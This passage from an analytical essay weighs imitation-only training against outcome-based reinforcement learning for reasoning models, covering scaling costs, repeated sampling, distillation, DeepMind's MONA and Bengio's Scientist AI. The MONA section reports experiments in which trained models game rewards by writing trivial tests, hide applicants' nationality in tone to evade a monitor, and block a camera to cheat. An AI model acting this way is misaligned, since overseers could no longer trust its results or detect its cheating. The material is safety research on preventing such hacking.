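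His evidence starts with two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. They plot o1's AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning and against the compute used to answer each question. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each seems to cover a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% with reinforcement learning would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much.

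A chart from the launch of o3 supports the estimate. It shows the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord also compared finished models and found that o1, which had about a tenth as much reinforcement learning as o3, needed about three times as many tokens to match it, as his rule predicts.

At first, scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to total training compute, because developers had used so little of it. Ord gives the example of a reasoning model whose total training compute is 1.01 times its base model's. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total to about 1.1 times. But in July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement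 learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly 10. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but treats the figure of 10,000 with caution. The estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning at a much smaller scale, models trained with a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast as those trained with GRPO, which DeepSeek used. OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs, and has probably made it more efficient since.

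The reply also questions whether long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Allowing for its higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch estimates that, across many tasks, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. Epoch admits that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to copy larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

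Epoch's criticism of the evidence is fair, and readers probably shouldn't rely much on the exact figure of 10,000. But even if Ord is right, his argument is of limited help to an imitation-only developer. It implies that rivals will stop gaining cheaply from more reinforcement learning, but they would keep what they had already gained. Epoch's point about falling costs is worse for the developer, whose best chance is in work where customers won't pay for long reasoning. That work shrinks as long reasoning gets cheaper.

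More compute per answer also can't fully replace reinforcement learning. Epoch notes that models trained with more reinforcement learning can do tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of extra reasoning, including many of the long software tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities.

### Which kinds of work gained

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures. The first is an index that combines many benchmarks. The second is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The third combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth is based on WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

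To test whether progress had sped up, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores and checked how well each predicted the later ones. On the first three measures, a straight line through all the models since 2023 predicted poorly. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

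If reasoning models improve faster than ordinary models, their lead grows every year. Suppose ordinary models gain 6 points a year on some index and reasoning models gain 15. A developer of ordinary models that starts 10 points behind will be 19 behind after a year and 28 after two. The researchers warn that the division between the two groups isn't clean, since developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months. The faster gains therefore can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. An imitation-only developer that found another way to make long reasoning useful might achieve some of them.

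WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on work under such tight limits. Epoch may also have missed a change in pace, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. This is weak evidence that gains from outcome-based training don't spread automatically to every programming task.

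The earlier study by Epoch AI found a similar pattern across a wider set of benchmarks. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them, but raised scores on most of the others by more than 5 points. Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can guess where a photograph was taken, or on a test of fiction writing. They gained a great deal in mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have worked hard.

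Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gap. Reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers, and o1 beat GPT-4.5 on it even though GPT-4.5 is known for its writing. Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to work that is hard to check. OpenAI, for example, developed general techniques for this while preparing a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs.

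Software engineering shows how quickly reasoning models can gain an advantage in an area where they had little. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was not much better than DeepSeek's ordinary model at repairing real software. Guo and colleagues explained that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because testing each attempt took so long. Three months later OpenAI (2025) released o3, which scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had trained it with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. An imitation-only developer that chose software repair as its market in January would have faced a much stronger competitor by April.

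Benchmarks probably overstate the gap in everyday work, because most of them consist of closed questions with answers a program can check. Epoch expects the benefits to spread to other work but to remain larger where answers are easy to check.

### The gap in late 2026

OpenAI no longer offers o3 in ChatGPT and is retiring it from its API, so the best public measurements of the gap describe models that most customers no longer use. If Epoch's two trend lines have held, the gap in programming and mathematics is now wider than it was between GPT-4o and o1. The change in writing and advice is less clear, because there was already little evidence of a gap there.

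A leading developer could measure the gap directly by fine-tuning a copy of one of its current base models only on answers written by people, then publishing its scores next to those of the finished reasoning model. Scores for the base model alone would help less, because it hasn't learned to answer questions. The experiment should be cheap for a company that already owns the base model, since Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. Collecting enough good human answers that no reasoning model had written or edited would be harder.

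If no developer publishes such scores, that isn't strong evidence that the gap is enormous. Ord points out that companies often keep training results confidential. Rivals could use scores from before and after reinforcement learning to judge how well a company's method works. A company also has little commercial reason to advertise how a weaker version of its product performs.

An absence of imitation-only products would be similarly hard to interpret. It would show that no leading company thinks the safety benefit is worth the lost performance, but not that the loss makes such a product useless. For perhaps 1% to 20% more than it paid for a base model, a company could add reinforcement learning and get a gain equivalent to roughly nine times the compute. Even a gain equivalent to twice the compute would have justified that expense, so companies would have adopted reinforcement learning whether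 the gap was small or large.

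## How much of the gap imitation can close

A developer who won't reward a model for results can try to recover some of what reasoning models gained. It could draw better answers from its base model, fine-tune on reasoning written by people, or fine-tune on the reasoning of a model that someone else trained with rewards. Copying a reasoning model recovers by far the most, but imitation then no longer limits the developer's model to human level.

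### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers measure what a model can do with repeated tries by its pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. Ordinary benchmark scores are pass@1, and the 16-attempt score in the chess experiments was pass@16. If a researcher collects n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

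where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With 2 correct answers in 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is already 45%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to ask whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions won when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the originals caught up and usually overtook them. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 821 competition problems that the researchers kept out of its training:

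| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt, but the model could no longer solve a few problems it had solved before. Given enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, training added one problem to those the model could solve and removed four.

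Some of these correct answers might be lucky guesses, since a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the base model rarely solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems from a school mathematics set and for 5 of 6 from AIME. The samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

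Yue and colleagues conclude that a model trained by reinforcement learning remains limited by what its base model can do. This is encouraging for developers who use only imitation, because their models already have most of the ability. But a base model given 256 attempts still scores more than 40 points higher than the trained model given one, so rivals using reinforcement learning could more than double their scores just by making their models more reliable on problems they can already solve.

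Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning does add abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain the disagreement with an experiment in which they knew exactly what was in the model's training data. They generated arithmetic word problems with a program and measured difficulty by the number of operations needed to solve each one. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

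On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems were used for reinforcement learning. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly harder than any in pretraining, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly makes a model more reliable on the kinds of problems covered by imitation, and adds new ability on problems just beyond them. Competition mathematics is common on the web, which would explain why Yue and colleagues found so little new ability.

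The same experiment shows that reinforcement learning depends on imitation. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer a skill from one setting to another, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools, when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but succeeded when it made up 1%.

The arithmetic experiments used tiny models. The runs that Yue and colleagues studied lasted only a few hundred steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,400, so they don't show whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. If the arithmetic result carries over to large models, an imitation-only developer could close much of the gap in well-documented subjects by sampling more answers, but this would not help with problems slightly beyond the written record, such as a new proof or an unfamiliar kind of software. Customers have the most reason to pay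 for a better model on those problems.

### Choosing among the attempts

A pass@256 of 69% means that at least one of 256 answers was correct on 69% of the problems. This helps a user only if there is a way to tell which answer is correct. A benchmark has an answer key and a software company can run tests, but a person asking for legal advice has no such check. Choosing the most common answer requires no check, but it did little to improve GPT-4o's score on AIME.

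A way to check a model's answers can improve its results a great deal. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe a method for the International Olympiad in Informatics. The contest lets contestants submit up to 50 programs per problem and tells them the score of each. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs, and software submits ten that differ from one another. The model then receives the scores and some of the better programs before it writes the next batch. After five rounds, a model that scored 291 of 600 points on the 2025 problems in a single attempt reached 468, enough for a gold medal.

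Choosing answers this way itself optimises for outcomes. Even if the model's weights come entirely from imitation, the whole system produces whatever passes the check, including programs that exploit a flaw in it. If the tests for the substring problem contained no long inputs, the slow program would pass along with the fast one.

Picking one of k attempts can make any particular output at most k times as likely as it was, whereas training has no such limit. If an imitator of people would write a certain dangerous plan once in a billion attempts, choosing from 256 attempts raises the chance to at most about one in four million. But the limit weakens fast when a system chooses among attempts at each of many steps. With 256 attempts at each of two steps, a particular pair of actions can become 65,536 times as likely, and an agent may take hundreds of steps. The limit also doesn't cover feeding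 the scores back into the prompt, as Ficek and colleagues do, because the later attempts come from a different prompt.

A developer could go further and fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts. This would be outcome-based training, even though the model copies example answers as in imitation, because the developer uses test results to choose those answers.

### Better sampling from a base model

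A developer could avoid the check by using the model's own probabilities. Yue and colleagues found signs that models trained by reinforcement learning give answers their base models already consider likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get such answers from the base model without training, example answers or a checker.

Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This differs from lowering a model's "temperature", the usual way to make it favor likely words, because temperature adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time, without accounting for how likely the rest of the answer is.

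Suppose a base model opens its solution to the substring problem with the sliding-window idea 40% of the time and can then finish in only one way. The other 60% of the time, it opens with the slow idea and finishes in one of three ways, each with an overall probability of 20%. With α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each complete solution. This gives the sliding window a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the slow idea a total weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so power sampling chooses the sliding window 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature by the same amount squares the probabilities of the openings instead, giving weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so the model chooses the slow idea 69% of the time.

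Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for long answers, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in everything written so far, and the model rewrites the text from there.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions and decides at random which to keep, with odds that favour the more probable text.
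4. After ten rewrites, the model writes the next block.

For a typical 679-token answer in the test, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

On 500 competition problems, a small mathematics model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning, so power sampling matched 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Power sampling also did better than the reinforcement-trained version on programming problems (57.3% against 53.7%), but that version had been trained only on mathematics. Some of the reinforcement-trained models were also weak comparisons. After reinforcement learning, one of the three models had barely improved on mathematics, and its programming score had fallen from 21.3% to 13.4%.

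In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning and tried power sampling on the original versions. On the same 500 problems, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems, it brought no consistent improvement, and the share of answers that broke off without a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

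Part of the difference arises because the two teams measured from different starting points. Karan and Du started from ordinary sampling, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues started from a model already running at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature alone had brought Karan and Du's mathematics model to 69.0%. From that starting point, power sampling recovered 61% of the gain, still far more than the later team's 27%, so the later team's reinforcement learning was probably also better.

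Length seems to be the main obstacle. The trained model's AIME answers averaged about 6,500 tokens, nearly ten times as long as those in Karan and Du's test. The number of tokens power sampling uses, relative to generating a single answer, grows in proportion to the answer's length. At their settings, an answer that long would take about 85 times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times as fast at similar accuracy, which could make the method practical but doesn't address the failures on hard problems. Power sampling therefore recovers least on problems that need long reasoning, which is also where Claude 3.7 and o1 gained most over ordinary models.

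In another experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that an imitator needed few changes to come close to the trained model's score. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write AIME answers, but wherever its preferred next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's instead. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, which had raised the score from 10.0% to 19.3%.

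Some of the help was trivial. The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain. Simple rules could not supply the rest. Trained models often write "Wait" before checking a step, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, the score fell to 4.5%. The base model can write each step of a good solution, but it doesn't reliably stop to check when it should. A developer without access to a reasoning model has no obvious way to find the right 4% of tokens.

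With 256 attempts, the base model caught up with its trained version, scoring 61.6% against 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture of the two reached 67.5%. Because the mixture is a different system from either model, Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that this result proves reinforcement learning creates new reasoning.

The human-level bound holds about as well under power sampling as under ordinary sampling. Power sampling uses no information about outcomes, and it cannot produce an answer that the imitator would never give. It also makes rare answers rarer, which is reassuring if those answers are dangerous, but brilliant and unusual solutions become rarer too.

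### Reasoning written by people

Fine-tuning on human reasoning most clearly preserves the bound, since the model learns only from text that people wrote. But there is less evidence about it than about the other options, and that evidence is discouraging.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) compares three kinds of training examples for reasoning: solutions that people wrote and carefully verified, model-written solutions with correct answers, and model-written solutions with wrong final answers. A weaker model fine-tuned on either kind of model-written solution did better than one fine-tuned on the human solutions. The paper attributes this to model-written solutions being closer to what the weaker model would write anyway, which makes them easier to learn from. If so, paying experts to write flawless solutions may be a poor investment, even for a developer with an unlimited budget.

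The finding doesn't rule out that better human data would help. Verified solutions usually leave out the checks and dead ends that are part of the reasoning that helps a language model. Experts who recorded everything they tried might produce better examples, though they would still record the steps a person needs to write down, which may differ from the steps a model needs.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that imitating human reasoning would be enough to close the gap. The experiment fine-tuned four small chat models on several versions of the same kind of reasoning: raw text from DeepSeek-R1, summaries and explanations of that text written by another model, and step-by-step solutions generated by an algorithm. The raw text worked best for three of the four models, although readers rated it the hardest to interpret.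 Text that people find natural to write or read may be worse training material.

The cost of this approach depends mostly on how many examples a model needs. If an expert paid $100 an hour takes five hours to solve a hard problem and write out every step, a thousand examples would cost $500,000. That is less than Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, but a million examples would cost $500 million.

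Two projects from 2025 suggest that about a thousand examples can be enough. A model called s1 was trained on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, and LIMO on 817. But the reasoning in the s1 set came from a reasoning model, so it doesn't show that a thousand human-written examples would work as well. Human experts would also struggle to write as much as reasoning models do. GLM-5.2, a strong Chinese reasoning model, writes an average of about 86,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, for each attempt at an International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problem.

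A small set of examples can work only if the base model already has most of the ability, which fits the results with many attempts. Using a small set also makes an experiment with human-written reasoning cheap enough for a medium-sized company. That experiment would be the most direct test of how much of the gap a developer can close by copying only people, though *Shape of Thought* gives some reason to expect a disappointing result.

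### Reasoning copied from reasoning models

Copying a reasoning model works much better. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists s1's examples among several sets of machine-written reasoning that have taught smaller models to reason well through fine-tuning, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller open models on reasoning written by its own model, DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues tested one of these, built on a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. It solved more problems than its base model however many attempts the two were given, whereas reinforcement learning helped only when attempts were few. Copying a strong teacher let the model solve problems that the base model didn't solve even with many attempts.

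The coding study by Ficek and colleagues compares imitation and reinforcement learning on a larger scale. They collected 22,000 programming problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reasoning model, write 1.2 million worked answers. They fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model, on those answers in three passes, then applied reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems. The scores below are for a single attempt. The IOI column gives the percentage of available points, and the other two give the percentage of problems solved in the 2025 world finals of a university contest (ICPC) and in a collection of contest problems.

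| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, before training | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After copying DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After copying and reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |

Imitation closed about three-quarters of the gap to the teacher on the IOI problems, and the student slightly overtook its teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro. Without imitation, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the IOI score only from 21.7% to 24.9%. After one, two or three passes through the teacher's answers, the same 30 steps gave scores of 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7%. With 200 attempts per problem, counting its best result on each part, the original model earned 272 points, fewer than the finished model earned with one attempt.

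These results make imitation look better than it is, for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning ran for only thirty steps, and the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 of its attempts fail, which happens often when the model starts out weak. Ficek and colleagues say only that reinforcement learning could not replace imitation within their budget. Second, Nvidia designed Nemotron-3-Nano for reasoning and had probably already trained it on outcomes, so no row in the table describes a system that learned only from people.

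The student model scored higher when it learned from a stronger teacher. Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger Nvidia model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on answers from two teachers. It scored 50.7% on the IOI problems after training on answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3%, and 59.4% after training on answers from GLM-5.2, which scored 66.0%. In both cases the student scored below its teacher, much as networks trained to copy the chess engine Stockfish end up slightly weaker than the engine.

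The team entered the GLM-trained version in an unofficial live run during IOI 2026, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4 of 600 points, above the best human contestant's 498.27 and the gold medal cutoff of 361.12. The system used up to 760 Nvidia chips and considered up to 1,000 programs per problem in its last round, so a good part of the result came from searching and checking. Still, the last stage of the model's training consisted entirely of copying example answers.

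Training a student to copy a reasoning model gives up the human-level bound, because the student learns whatever earned its teacher a reward, whether or not any person would do it. If the teacher learned to special-case the tests when it couldn't solve a problem, the student would pick up the same habit from its answers. Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good imitator wouldn't seize power because no human has done so doesn't apply to the student either, since it isn't imitating a human.

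A developer could try to keep some of the safety by copying only the teacher's mathematics and programming answers and having people read them first. But a person reading at a normal pace would need about six hours to read one answer of the length that DeepSeek-V4-Flash typically writes for an IOI problem, and Ficek and colleagues used 1.2 million answers. Readers also found this kind of text the hardest to interpret.

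Developers can at least copy a teacher model with less computing power than reinforcement learning needs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published handbook, reports that Alibaba's Qwen team used one form of distillation to reach a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing power that reinforcement learning needed. The student model writes its own attempts, and training moves its choice of each token towards the teacher's. The figure is second-hand and excludes the computing power used to train the teacher.

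A developer that copies reasoning models needs a rival to pay for training a better one first, and judging by the IOI scores, it will usually end up somewhat behind that rival. If every company gave up outcome-based training, there would be no new reasoning models to copy, and imitators could advance only as far as the last ones anyone had trained.

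## Two ways to avoid outcome rewards without a human-level bound

A developer who distrusts outcome-based training has options besides imitation. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed keeping reinforcement learning but changing what it rewards. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to train a model to judge which statements are true, without using reinforcement learning. Neither plan would limit a system to what people can do. If either works, a developer could avoid the main dangers of outcome-based training while giving up less capability than it would with imitation.

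### Rewarding steps or answers

DeepMind's proposal builds on the older question of whether a model learns better from feedback on its final answer or on each step of its reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. One version of a 70-billion-parameter base model was given five worked examples, then trained on its own solutions that reached the right number. Another was trained only to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Raters then looked for reasoning mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers from each model.

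| What the model learned from | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions that reached the right number | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on single steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

A reward model is a second network that scores the first network's output. Each system produced 96 answers. Systems without a reward model gave the most common answer, and systems with one used its scores to choose.

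In 2022, training models to imitate people produced about as many right answers as outcome-based training, and probably fewer that rested on faulty reasoning. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

Rewards from a model trained only on final answers did not make the reasoning worse. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model agreed more closely with human judgments of individual steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

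Imitation soon fell behind reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of reinforcement learning on about 7,000 school problems, far less than DeepSeek-R1-Zero or o1 received. Feedback on steps also took a lot of human labor. After the researchers discarded about a fifth of the data as unreliable, they had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions judged by people.

In the version with step-level rewards, each step counted as a separate episode, so a step got no extra reward for leading to a right answer later. DeepMind returned to this idea in 2025 as a safety measure.

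### How MONA changes the reward

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. They worry most about multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later cheat. An overseer who checks each step may see nothing wrong with any of them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step i that leads to the largest expected total of

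rᵢ + γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the last step)

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The later terms are what teach a system to plan ahead, and also what teach it to set up a cheat. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes all of them and adds one new term:

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

The first part, rᵢᴵ, is the immediate reward for the step. The second, rᵢᴬ, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A system trained this way can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

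Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence only the immediate state, reward and approval. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. The MONA agent may therefore still try to fool the overseer about the current step.

### Three test environments

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. For each programming problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The program earned reward for passing the model's own tests, and the reward for writing tests counted a tenth as much.

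Suppose the model can write thorough tests or trivial ones, both correct, and its program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no discounting, thorough tests earn a total reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and trivial tests earn 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so training does not favour the trivial ones.

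The results matched this arithmetic. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but scored much better on held-out tests. However, Gemini was already so good at these problems that the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

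In the second test, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, but cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal applicants' nationality through its tone. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had identical finances, but the model described the English teacher's more doubtfully. The monitor did not detect this. Swapping applicants' nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but barely changed the MONA agent's. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and lost the extra accuracy from using it, which the designers had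 never wanted.

The third test was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, and the game ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. If an honest agent took 10 moves and a cheating agent took 25, the honest one would earn 0.90 and the cheating one 1.75. An agent trained with MONA did not learn to cheat, while agents that optimised over longer periods learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task, but the researchers could still find a setting that worked well without cheating.

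For MONA to work, approval has to rest on whether a plan looks good in advance, not on how it turned out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and approving whatever ended well. The cheating returned. The trained model encoded nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy inferred it from the tone.

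A fourth experiment was inconclusive. In a series of auctions, the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training the agents sometimes tried colluding but then went back to competing, so MONA had nothing to prevent. Together the experiments support the main claim, but only in two-step tasks or on a toy grid, and the researchers designed each one to reward cheating.

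### What a developer gives up by using MONA

Unlike imitation, MONA can take a system beyond its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an overseer who approves each action according to how well an expert would do from there. If the estimates are exact and training finds the best action each time, then in every situation s

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s)

where V is the expected total reward from that situation onwards. Consider a chess coach who rates each possible move by how well the coach would do from the resulting position. A student who always plays the highest-rated move will do at least as well as the coach, and better wherever the coach would have chosen a worse move. A perfect imitator of the coach would only equal the coach. Real overseers' estimates are not exact, so in practice a MONA agent could do worse.

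MONA still misses the best strategies when people can't recognise them in advance. In the second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move baffled top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would have given the move little approval beforehand, so MONA would have been very unlikely to teach it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a real loss of ability when the reward is exact, as in Go, but when the reward has flaws, some of the lost reward would have come from cheating.

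How much capability a language-model developer would lose by using MONA depends on what counts as a step. In *MONA* a step ends when the system receives a reward or a response from its surroundings. A reasoning model that thinks for 30,000 tokens and then submits one answer has taken a single step, so MONA would leave DeepSeek's training on mathematics essentially unchanged. The developer would keep most of the gains that separated o1 from GPT-4o. It would lose capability on longer tasks, such as those in which an agent edits files, runs programs and reads the results over several hours.

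That advantage is also a weakness, because MONA does not prevent cheating within a step, and a model can hard-code a test's expected outputs in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. A 30,000-token answer may already be too large, and a very capable system might need steps so small that they seriously constrain it. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise that counts rewards from the next few steps and uses approval for everything after that. This usually makes the system both more capable and more likely to cheat.

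Training on approval also requires an overseer, which could be a person, a reward model or another AI. Because training happens before deployment, a developer could even commission a research project to judge a single decision. A cheap AI overseer may be easier to fool, while a person judging thousands of steps is slow and expensive. Imitation avoids the time and expense of oversight only if good demonstrations already exist.

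Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, because people might not notice such systems cheating. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking, and that the risks were limited. Developers therefore had no immediate reason to accept the loss of performance.

### Training a model to judge what is true

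Bengio objects to imitation as well as to outcome-based training. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asks whether it is wise to keep imitating people, with their biases and capacity for deception, as machines approach or surpass human ability. He launched LawZero, a non-profit, in Montreal in June 2025 to build an alternative called Scientist AI, which he had already described with Michael Cohen and others in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

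A language model in pretraining learns what somebody would write next. Scientist AI would learn how probable it is that a given statement is true. Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The plan starts with much of the same text that developers use today but labels it differently. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the material as follows:

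- **Communication acts.** Most text becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. A web page claiming that a diet cures cancer becomes "this site claimed that the diet cures cancer".
- **Factual statements.** Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs enter as plain facts.

The model then has to explain why people said what they said. For every recorded claim, one candidate explanation has to be that the claim is true. Others might be that the writer was mistaken, joking or paid.

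As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer review says that a phone's battery lasts two days. Before reading it, the model gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. It estimates that a reviewer would write this half the time if it were true and a fifth of the time if it were false. The probability after reading the review is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 52%

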